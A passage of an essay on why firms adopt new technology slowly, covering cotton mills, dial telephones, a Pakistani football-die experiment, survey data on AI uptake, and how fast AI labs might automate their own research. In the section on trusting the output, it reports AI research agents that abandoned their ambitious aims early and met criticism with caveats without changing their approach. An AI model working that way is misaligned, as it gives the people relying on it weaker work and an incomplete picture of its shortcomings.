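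Productivity also depended on when a mill opened. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years produced about 78 per cent more per worker than older ones. Workers in the older mills had more practice with the machines, so learning to operate them was probably not the main difficulty. But a newer mill could copy a better design, while an older one was stuck with its building. Newer machines alone are unlikely to explain the gap, which stayed large when Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of machine or the number of spindles per worker. By 1840 younger mills had no advantage.

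Knowledge of good designs seems to have spread over short distances. For example, English engineers came to Toulouse to build a mill, and other local owners then hired some of them. In 1806, cotton mills close to a highly productive mill were more productive than others in the same district. This pattern was much weaker in the other two industries, and in cotton by 1840.

Mill owners also had to learn how to pay workers. Home spinners had been paid by the piece, but in a mill the production line set the pace, and no one could easily tell how much each worker contributed. British mills tried paying teams, and even hired families as a unit. Around 1830 they settled on wages high enough to make workers want to keep their jobs. One historian estimates that it took two generations to find efficient ways of managing mill workers.

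The evidence is strong that many mills were badly organised and that the industry improved by replacing them. The evidence on which mistakes mattered is less direct. Because the floor plans and the productivity figures come from different sources, Juhász and colleagues could not check whether well-designed mills produced more per worker, only that mills with moderate designs were more likely to survive. France was also at war for much of the period, and a blockade kept out British yarn. The closing of the gap between mills holds up after checks for region, wartime battles, access to markets and mill size, but the surveys were 34 years apart, so they cannot show how quickly owners learned.

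Owners had a reason to wait if late entrants could copy what early ones had paid to discover. Juhász and colleagues suggest that this slowed adoption further, but they do not test it.

### When workers lose from a better method

Firms can also reject a technology that needs almost no reorganisation. In 2011 about 135 firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, made some 30 million footballs a year. Cutters stamp the 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons of a standard ball from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, do not fit together without gaps, so cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent of each sheet they used for pentagons.

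Eric Verhoogen, an economist studying the industry, noticed a different cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and the architect Annalisa Guzzini used it to design a die that cut 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of about 250. The die would lower the median firm's total costs by about 0.8 per cent, even if the firm had to pay for twice as much time cutting pentagons. Profit margins in the industry were about 8 per cent, and the median firm could recover the full cost of switching in 43 days.

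In May 2012, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, with a blueprint and a demonstration (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 firms nothing. They planned to study how the idea spread from the first group to the others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had made at least 1,000 balls with the die. None of the 18 firms given cash had done so, and only one of the 79 given nothing had.

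When the economists asked 18 of the firms why they were not using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. More than 90 per cent of firms in Sialkot paid cutters by the piece. The new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so they would earn less per hour while the owner kept the savings on leather. Some cutters therefore played down its benefits. One told his firm's owner that he got only two to four extra pentagons from each sheet, after privately telling the economists that he got ten to twelve. The one firm that adopted the die without being given it was among the largest in the city and paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus. It had ordered 32 of the dies by August 2013.

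Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second experiment in September 2013. They randomly chose 15 of the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. In each firm, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the new die well. They included printers because the new pairs of pentagons needed a different printing screen. The other 16 firms got a reminder of the die's benefits and an offer of another demonstration.

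Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. In the bonus group, eight of the thirteen accepted the offer and five adopted the die within six months. In the other group, none adopted it in that time and one did in the next six months. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the chance of adoption by 27 to 32 percentage points. The size of the effect is very uncertain with so few firms, but the effect remains statistically significant in tests suited to small samples.

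Atkin and colleagues also explained the problem with piece rates to owners in the bonus group, which may have made a difference by itself. They argue that neither drawing the owners' attention to the die nor the small subsidy for switching can explain the result. The bonus also worked partly by showing each owner what his cutter could do with the die, information that they think cutters had been withholding.

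An owner could have paid the same $270 bonus himself, and the new die saved the median firm $413 a month. According to *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, follow-up surveys suggested that some owners worried about upsetting existing pay arrangements and that others did not know of alternatives. Workers also had doubts. One cutter turned down the bonus because he expected that the owner would not pay him for the extra panels, and said the money was "not worth all the tensions in future".

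### Four causes of delay

The three cases suggest four reasons why a firm may be slow to use a machine that works, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

| Cause of delay | Where the evidence is strongest | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependent tasks: other work has to change before the machine pays | AT&T | Automating one task changed many other jobs. That this caused the delay before 1919 is plausible but unmeasured. |
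| Trial and error: nobody yet knows how to organise the work | French cotton mills | Early mills varied enormously and most failed. Poor organisation is the likeliest reason. |
| Misaligned incentives: people whose help the firm needs would lose from the change | Pakistani football makers | A randomised experiment shows that a bonus for workers raised adoption, in a small sample. |
| Minimum scale: the machine pays only above a certain size | AT&T | Large cities clearly switched first. Why their savings were larger is less certain. |

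The football experiment is the only one of these studies in which researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the result. It also shows that conflicting incentives can stop adoption on their own, since the die required few other changes and nearly every firm was large enough to profit from it. The French and American evidence concerns much larger changes, which no one could have assigned at random.

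The causes also lead to different patterns of adoption. Where tasks depend on one another, a firm may appear to do nothing for years and then change everything at once, as AT&T did in each city. Minimum scale spreads these sudden changes over decades, because places become large enough for the machine, or the machine becomes cheap enough for them, at different times. Trial and error lasts until firms find and copy a good design. In cotton that took decades, partly because correcting a mistake could mean abandoning a building. A conflict over pay can last indefinitely if nobody addresses it, but five of the football firms adopted the new die within six months of a bonus being offered.

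## How fast ordinary firms and scientists are taking up AI

Firms outside the AI industry have taken up AI quickly, partly because an office worker can try a chatbot in a web browser without waiting for new buildings or equipment. Estimates of the share that use it range from a tenth to nine tenths, depending on whom a survey covers and what counts as use.

The US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent to about 10 per cent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 per cent.

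AI use in healthcare has kept rising since. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows it going from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 19.5 per cent in early May 2026 and 24.6 per cent in early October. The rise after early May was more than twice the rise before it. A presidential order then made the Census Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new wording seems to have made little difference, since the next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

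### How the answer depends on the question

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared the Census results with two other American surveys from late 2025. One asked individuals whether they used generative AI for work. The other asked senior executives about their firms and weighted each firm by its number of employees.

Two more recent estimates cover unusual groups of firms. Ramp, which processes business expenses, found that 55.9 per cent of its customers bought an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that 36 per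 cent of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| What counts as use | Who is counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | US firms | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| AI in any business function, past two weeks | US firms | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same | US firms, weighted by staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
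| Any AI, according to executives | US firms, weighted by staff | November 2025 | 78% |
| Any use of generative AI for work | US workers | November 2025 | 41% |
| Daily use of generative AI for work | US workers | November 2025 | 12% |
| A payment for an AI product that month | Ramp's customers | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Regular use in at least one business function | McKinsey's respondents, 97 countries | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |

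The gap between the Census Bureau's 18 per cent at the end of 2025 and the executives' 78 per cent is the hardest to explain. Allen attributes much of it to firm size. About 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 per cent with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers and use AI the most. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, the figure rose only to 32 per cent. Weighting therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as using AI. Executives may know of more uses of AI than whoever fills in a government form, or feel more pressure to report some.

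Far fewer firms use AI in core production than use it anywhere in the business. When the Census Bureau broadened its question beyond production, reported use in manufacturing rose from about 5 to 12 per cent, which suggests that most manufacturers using AI used it only outside production. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with AI used it most often for sales and marketing (52 per cent), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent), and least often for production, distribution and sourcing. More than half of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions.

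### Which firms use AI

Large firms use AI most, but small ones are not far behind. Willison's averages of the Census results up to early October 2026 show that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49 and 23.3 per cent of those with fewer than five. Dial telephones spread far less evenly, reaching most large cities long before small towns. A chatbot subscription costs about as much per person in a small firm as in a large one, so being small is less of a barrier than it was with dial telephones. Part of the remaining difference comes from asking whether a firm uses AI at all, because a firm with a thousand employees is more likely than a firm with three to have someone who does.

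Differences between industries are larger. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in early May at 39.7 per cent in the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail. Agriculture, transport and construction also lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

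Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average across the four countries, 69 per cent of firms used AI. American executives were the most optimistic, expecting AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.25 per cent over three years, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent for all four countries.

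### Early losses in American factories

Few studies have measured what happens to a firm's productivity after it adopts AI. The most detailed is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its surveys predate ChatGPT, so it covers older kinds of machine learning, such as software that spots defective products on camera or predicts when a machine will break down.

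McElheran and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of plant managers in 2021, and analysed about 28,500 plants. About 23 per cent of American plants used AI for something. The economists also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, and tracked their growth to 2021. They scored each plant or firm on how widely it used AI, and estimated the effect of raising this score by one standard deviation, a measure of how much plants typically differ.

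The study found that, among plants of similar size, age, equipment, software and management, those with one standard deviation more AI use had 1.3 per cent lower total factor productivity. It also compared each firm with itself over time, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012, and found a loss of about 2 per cent. Both comparisons could mislead if adopters differed from other firms in ways the data did not record.

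The economists therefore looked for something that led plants to use more AI but had no other connection with their productivity, and chose managers' answers about what had held AI back. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use and produced about 6 per cent less per worker. If AI was the only reason for the lower output, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use would cut output per worker by more than half. The same method gives a 44 per cent fall in total factor productivity.

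That estimate describes only plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample. It also multiplies a small difference, and any error in it, by about twelve. For example, a manager who has never considered using AI is unlikely to complain of a shortage of AI experts, so the plants that did not mention a shortage may include some badly run ones. McElheran and colleagues checked for such problems in small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where expertise made no clear difference to AI use. It made no clear difference to productivity there either, which supports their method. Still, the losses of 1 to 2 per cent are a better guide to the average adopter.

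Most of the productivity loss was at older plants. The third method showed no clear effect on productivity at plants less than 25 years old. Older plants also dropped management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary staff and making sure they knew the production targets, which may explain about half of their loss. Plants that took up AI also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. The disruption was therefore real and not just an effect of how accountants record investment, which can produce a J-curve by itself.

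The firm data imply that AI use was associated with higher productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lower productivity in older ones. Firms that focused on new products and markets lost less productivity than others. Like the owners of new cotton mills, young manufacturers had fewer established methods to abandon.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Each standard deviation of additional AI use was associated with 0.8 per cent more growth in employment, 0.5 per cent more in revenue and 0.3 per cent more in revenue per worker. For the youngest firms, the extra growth in revenue per worker was about 2 per cent. An extra 0.3 per cent is small compared with an initial loss of about 2 per cent, so the average early adopter may not have recovered by 2021. McElheran and colleagues warn that these figures are probably too favourable, partly because they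 leave out firms that closed.

### Scientists outside AI labs

McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* that "AI isn't plug-and-play." Kevin Boudreau and co-authors argue in *This Time Is Different* (2026) that generative AI is plug-and-play in science. They searched the titles and abstracts of scientific papers for AI terms and found 4.8 million papers published between 1950 and 2024. They then compared generative AI with two earlier waves, deep learning (training networks with many layers) and natural language processing (the older methods for analysing text).

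The number of papers on generative AI grew by 33 to 69 per cent a year, depending on the starting year, compared with 19 to 21 per cent for natural language processing and 13 to 18 per cent for deep learning. Growth in generative AI papers peaked at about 90 per cent in 2023. By 2024, they outnumbered papers on the other two combined in the humanities, which had made little use of earlier AI.

Papers that named ready-made tools, such as ChatGPT, were spread more evenly across fields than papers about the underlying algorithms. Boudreau and co-authors measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a technology is spread equally across fields and close to 1 when one field has nearly all of it. The coefficient was 0.45 for tools, lower than for either earlier wave, but 0.66 for algorithms, higher than for either. Papers naming tools had about three authors on average, compared with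 more than four for algorithms, and were about half as likely to include a computer scientist.

These results support the idea that a chatbot needs less complementary investment than earlier AI did, but only about 15 per cent of the generative AI papers named a tool. Many of those papers study ChatGPT's effects, for instance on teaching, rather than using it to do research. A single author can write such a paper in any field without a programmer's help. The search also misses scientists who use a chatbot to write code or edit text, since few would mention this in an abstract.

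Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a worldwide survey in which 58 per cent of researchers said they used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 per cent in 2024. Only 27 per cent thought they had enough training to use them.

AI may speed up some stages of research more than others, and the slower stages then limit overall progress. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. If AI helps it think of fifteen and test twelve, it has 50 per cent more ideas but tests only 20 per cent more, and its backlog of untested hypotheses grows by three a month.

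Google DeepMind expects checking ideas to become a bottleneck as AI agents take on more research. Its *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

### Comparison with earlier technologies

Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work, whereas electric lighting and home computers took decades to reach half of households. Generative AI arrived when most offices already had computers and the internet, so its users had little to buy or install.

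The difference is smaller for use in production. The share of North Carolina cotton mills with electricity rose by just under 4 percentage points a year between 1905 and 1926. Since November 2025, the share of American firms using AI in any business function has grown about twice as fast. But a firm counts as using AI if it drafts one advertisement with it, whereas electrifying a mill meant changing how it powered its machines. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services is a closer equivalent, and it grew by only about 3 points a year between 2023 and 2025. Technologies often spread slowly at first, so that rate may understate how fast AI will enter production later.

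Economists may also need time to agree on AI's effects. They took about 13 years to reach a consensus after Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026).

### Why use can spread faster than gains

Most firms that use AI have noticed little effect so far. About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tabarrok notes that in the Census survey of winter 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment over six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

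One reason is that many people use AI for only a small part of their work. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI made those hours 50 per cent more productive, an executive with a 40-hour week would get about 2 per cent more done, which would be hard to notice in a firm's results. Firms also use AI mostly outside core production, where savings may not let them make or sell more. Those that do use it in core production may lose output at first, as the older factories did. In research, extra ideas are of little use until somebody tests them.

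Average productivity can rise even when most executives correctly report no effect. If one firm in ten becomes 5 per cent more productive and the others do not change, the average rises by 0.5 per cent. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that an Atlanta Fed working paper of March 2026 found productivity gains that varied between sectors, and that the bank expected them to grow, especially in finance and highly skilled services.

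Surveys of AI use are a poor way to measure how much firms gain from it. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with better commercial results used AI more broadly, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on it. Only about 10 per cent of the businesses that were sent the questions answered them, and businesses interested in AI may have been more willing to reply. Managers also miss some use by their staff. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, but only 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function.

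A yes-or-no question also misses changes in how much work AI does. A firm that used a chatbot for emails in 2024 and has coding agents writing most of its software in 2026 would answer yes both times. AI could therefore take over a large share of a firm's work within months without changing the adoption rate. Allen suggests studying how many tokens customers buy. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. A few fields, such as software engineering, may account for a large part of the total.

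## Whether the causes of past delays apply inside an AI lab

A firm that builds a technology does not always adopt it quickly. AT&T made its own equipment and still took 59 years to convert its exchanges to dial. But coding agents help labs design their successors, which dial exchanges did not do for AT&T. Labs also have other advantages that telephone companies and cotton mills lacked.

### Why labs might adopt AI faster

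In *Four views of AI automation* (2025), the AI researcher Daniel Paleka compares four levels at which people study automation: the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy. He thinks the lab has the most control over how fast it automates. Its managers know which steps hold up research and can train models to do them. They can also record what researchers do and train models to imitate it. They can move staff and computers freely, whereas a whole economy depends on slow institutions. And a lab that becomes more productive can use the time it saves to raise its productivity further.

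Competition gives labs a strong reason to use this power. Paleka says in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that automating AI research is, for now, the only goal of any lab hoping to win the race. Such a lab has little reason yet to automate anything else, except to earn or raise money.

Paleka also argues that labs can speed up research long before AI can do a whole project. Agents can turn instructions into code, run experiments, look for bugs, spot anomalies in data and flag training runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and a lab can collect many examples of each and score the results. Training AI to choose good ideas is much harder, because evidence that an idea was good is scarce and arrives long afterwards.

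The policy analyst Dean Ball reaches a similar view in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. Ball imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, where 800 look for small improvements to existing methods and 200 explore new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing software, which AI already does well. Models rarely have great insights of their own, but each person who does could use many models as junior researchers to test those insights.

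Ball is less sure how much faster the models would then improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a lab's methods become about four times as efficient each year. Ball says that with ten times as many researchers, the yearly gain could in an extreme case be fortyfold. He thinks eightfold or even 4.8-fold is more plausible, since people may already have been finding most of the practical improvements. Because these gains compound, a lab at the old pace would make an eightfold gain in 18 months. Making that gain in 12 months would be only 1.5 times as fast, and even a fortyfold yearly gain would be only about 2.7 times as fast. Labs could therefore hand over most of this work quickly without a comparable jump in the pace of progress.

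### Invention and diffusion

The best-known argument that AI will change the world slowly comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and they distinguish several stages that people often treat as one. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is developing products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision to use a product. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, summarises diffusion as the changes in procedures, organisations, laws and norms that support adoption.

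Later stages also hold back earlier ones, because developers need to learn from real use. *Lab vs. Life* repeats the essay's comparison of the program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each version worked on the road. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases "within real organizations doing real tasks".

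An AI lab is a real organisation, and its agents need to learn its own tasks. All four stages still happen there, but with much less time between them. A lab can give a new model to its researchers as soon as it works, without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator, and can train the next model on what went wrong. Cotra therefore counts a lab's internal use among the easy sources of training data. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* stresses how slowly industries absorb AI, but it too applies this point more to the wider economy than to models improving themselves.

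The distinction between invention and diffusion is thus a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals and law firms, but a weak reason to expect it in labs. Narayanan himself mostly applies it to the world outside labs. He told Cotra that AI's effects there would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". Cotra worried that labs would use AI almost entirely for their own research, so its effects elsewhere would come late and suddenly. She asked what he would think if records from inside the companies showed AI systems rapidly taking on the work of team leaders, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

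Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more attention to self-improvement. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if labs achieve it. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that labs could achieve at least some forms of it, but that it would not suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects society. They also plan regular tests of how close AI is to automating its own research.

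Whether a lab can reorganise quickly is a separate question, and the answer differs for each of the causes that delayed earlier firms.

### Old equipment and minimum scale

Factories put off electrification partly because they would have had to scrap working steam engines and buildings full of shafts. Existing equipment is unlikely to delay an AI lab much, because its most expensive equipment is its computers, and agents run on the same kind of computer as experiments do. Some of a lab's software and procedures only suit people, such as its monitoring screens, but the lab can rewrite these without waiting for them to wear out, and agents can do much of the rewriting.

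Labs are also young (OpenAI was founded in 2015), and among American manufacturers the early losses from AI were mainly in older firms. The comparison is only suggestive, because the manufacturers used earlier kinds of AI for very different work.

AT&T automated its small telephone exchanges last, so small towns waited decades for dial telephones, because automating an exchange was worthwhile only above a certain size. Scale hardly matters to an AI lab as a whole, since it develops an agent once, gives it to thousands of employees and also sells it to customers. But scale does matter for individual tasks. Researchers write code all day, so training a model to do it repays the cost, and there are plenty of examples to train on. They may decide how to use a very large training run only a few times a year, which is too rarely to repay the cost or provide many examples. Labs will therefore probably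 automate rare decisions last.

### Tasks that depend on one another

AT&T could not automate connecting calls without changing billing, telephone numbers and much else. Agents cause less disruption because they produce the same things people do, such as code, charts and memos. A colleague can review an agent's code without changing how the rest of the project works. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, partial automation fails when a firm saves a lot by doing every task the same way. That saving seems small in a lab, so automating one task at a time is worthwhile.

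Dependence between tasks limits the gains even where it doesn't delay adoption. In his conference talk, Narayanan divided software engineering into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. AI mainly speeds up execution, which he puts at about a third of the work. If AI did that third a hundred times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.5 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same law to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026).

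The limit depends on what AI can help with. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of an AI researcher's time, which would raise the limit from 1.5 to 2. Paleka's list includes monitoring and checking as well as coding. Narayanan argued in September 2026 that even if AI did every task anyone could specify, people would still have to do essential, hard-to-describe work between those tasks. He may be right about today's research, but much of that work exists because people need to brief one another and agree on what to do next.

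Interdependence could become more important later. If agents passed results to one another faster than anyone could read them, a single human step would hold up all the work that depended on it. A lab would then have a reason to remove all the remaining human steps at once, as AT&T did when it converted a whole city on one day. This is speculation, but a handover that began one task at a time could end abruptly in this way.

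### Finding the best way to organise

The first French cotton manufacturers could buy good machines but did not know how to run a mill, and labs have a similar problem. Nobody has settled how many agents should work on a project, how they should divide the work or when they should ask a person for help. Epoch AI points out in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that methods of coordinating many agents, such as Anthropic's agent teams, are themselves a technology that has to be developed. In the past such methods usually kept up with the supply of researchers, but Epoch AI thinks they may become a more serious limit if automation increases that supply very quickly.

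Labs can correct mistakes far faster than mill owners could. A mill with the wrong floor plan often had to close, whereas a lab can let several teams work in different ways for a month and then copy the best. But research is harder to evaluate than yarn, because although its output is easy to count, its value often becomes clear only in retrospect. Narayanan warns that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down, and that firms may optimise for the wrong thing. A lab can partly guard against this by testing whether its models improve, but it can't easily tell which change in working methods was responsible.

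This cause of delay applies to labs, but probably for months or a few years rather than decades. Labs' methods are too new to have a long record, so this range is a judgement based on how easily labs can experiment.

### Researchers' incentives

The football cutters in Sialkot resisted a better die because it lowered their pay. AI researchers aren't paid by the piece, and automating research is an open goal of the companies they chose to join. Their employers also have a strong reason to save labour, because labs offer the most sought-after staff tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Ball. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) criticise the field for putting too much effort into replacing people and too little into helping them, which they attribute partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. If they are right, labs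 are more likely to automate too eagerly than too reluctantly.

Resistance to automation is more plausible in choosing what to research than in coding. Ball describes how a researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, winning over colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power. He expects this bargaining to be much harder to automate than coding. The people who influence a lab's direction would have to approve letting an AI system choose the experiments, and they would lose that influence if they did. Conflicting incentives are therefore a weak reason to expect delays in automating coding but a better reason to expect them in automating the allocation of computing power, though the evidence for either is indirect.

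### Trusting the output

AT&T's regional managers doubted that automatic exchanges would be reliable, and for years they were right. AI labs have the same reliability problem with agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on an AI model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would any submission.

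Both agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

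The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. The agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and labs have since released stronger models. However, Kirgis and colleagues got similar results on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Labs also don't need agents to work alone for six days. As Paleka points out, AI that is bad at whole projects can still greatly speed up the people who run them. The experiment is better evidence that experts had to check the agents' conclusions than that the agents were of little use.

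How much checking an agent needs depends on how predictably it fails. If an agent succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks, and they are always the same seven kinds out of ten, a lab can hand those over without checking them. If it might fail at any of the ten, someone has to check them all. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between these cases. The group measured reliability separately, including whether an agent gives consistent results and can tell when it has made a mistake. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

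Some work is easy to trust because a computer can check it. If an agent claims to have made a program faster, a lab can time the program. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect quick progress in the speed and efficiency of AI systems, but not in research where success is hard to recognise. Labs may also keep people involved for safety. In a September 2026 post that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Competition will make that restraint harder to maintain, because a lab that checks less can move faster.

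Lack of trust is probably the past cause of delay that applies most strongly to AI labs. Better models could also remove this cause faster than any other, since a model that accurately flagged its own errors would need much less checking.

### A tool that changes every few months

A motor that a factory bought in 1900 was much the same in 1910, but coding agents improve so often that a lab may reorganise around one and find the arrangement out of date before the benefits have made up for the effort. Narayanan says he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working with AI, and feels as if he were on a treadmill. He regards this as reinvesting time that AI saves him, but it would take up a quarter of a 40-hour week.

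Suppose a team can either reorganise thoroughly, which takes a month of its working time and then raises its output by 20 per cent, or make a lighter change, which takes a week and raises output by 10 per cent. The table shows the team's net gain in months of work.

| Change | Cost | Use needed to break even | Net gain if it lasts 4 months | Net gain if it lasts 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 month | 5 months | −0.2 | 1.4 |
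| Light | ¼ month | 2½ months | 0.15 | 0.95 |

If a new model makes the arrangement obsolete after four months, the team does better with the light change, although the thorough one would be worth more over a year. Rapid progress could therefore keep labs in something like the first stage of electrification, with agents doing old jobs in old workflows. That stage would end if the benefits of reorganising kept growing. Once a thorough reorganisation raised output by more than 25 per cent, the team would recover the output lost to reorganising within four months. Several teams might reach that point at about the same time, and a lab that had put off reorganising could then change quickly.

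The numbers are invented, and they overstate the difficulty for two reasons. First, some of the changes a lab makes for one model, such as adding automatic tests and written procedures, will also help the next. Second, better models may need less reorganisation. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to redesign jobs around them. Labs also have an advantage over their customers because they know what their next model can do before they release it.

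### Whether automating first means automating steadily

Paleka expects automation to advance more steadily in AI research than in other intellectual work, because labs are working on it first. They work on it constantly, so it would be odd if they had left large, easy gains unused. In other fields, such gains can build up until labs start working on those fields. A teacher or novelist might then experience a more sudden change than an AI researcher does. Paleka predicts that there will be a year or two when public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

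This is a good argument about which fields will change most suddenly, but it doesn't show how long the change will take in any of them. Labs could automate AI research steadily and still go from automating half of the work to nearly all of it within a year. Steady effort also doesn't guarantee steady results, and Paleka says he doesn't know whether progress will be smooth all the way.

Only a handful of labs build frontier models, too few to smooth out sudden changes as thousands of factories did during electrification. Any smoothness has to come from the dozens of different tasks inside each lab. AI can take over coding, monitoring and data analysis at different times, so its share of the work rises gradually. But people check nearly every task for the same reason, that they can't rely on an agent to notice its own mistakes. If a new model could do that reliably, labs could cut back on checking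 across most of their research at once.

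## Economic models of partly automated research, and forecasts of full automation

How much a lab gains from cutting back on checking depends on how much other work people still have to do. Suppose AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did it, while people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take one month now takes (1 − s) months of human work plus s/k months of AI work, so

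speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law in full. The table shows how many times faster the project goes.

| Share that AI does | AI ten times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

A steady handover of research to AI can produce a late, steep rise in speed. If AI's share of the work starts at 50 per cent and rises by ten points a year, and its part takes no time, research goes from 2 to 2.5 times the old speed in the first year and from 5 to 10 times in the fourth. Going from 90 to 99 per cent makes research ten times faster still, because it cuts the human part from a tenth of the project to a hundredth.

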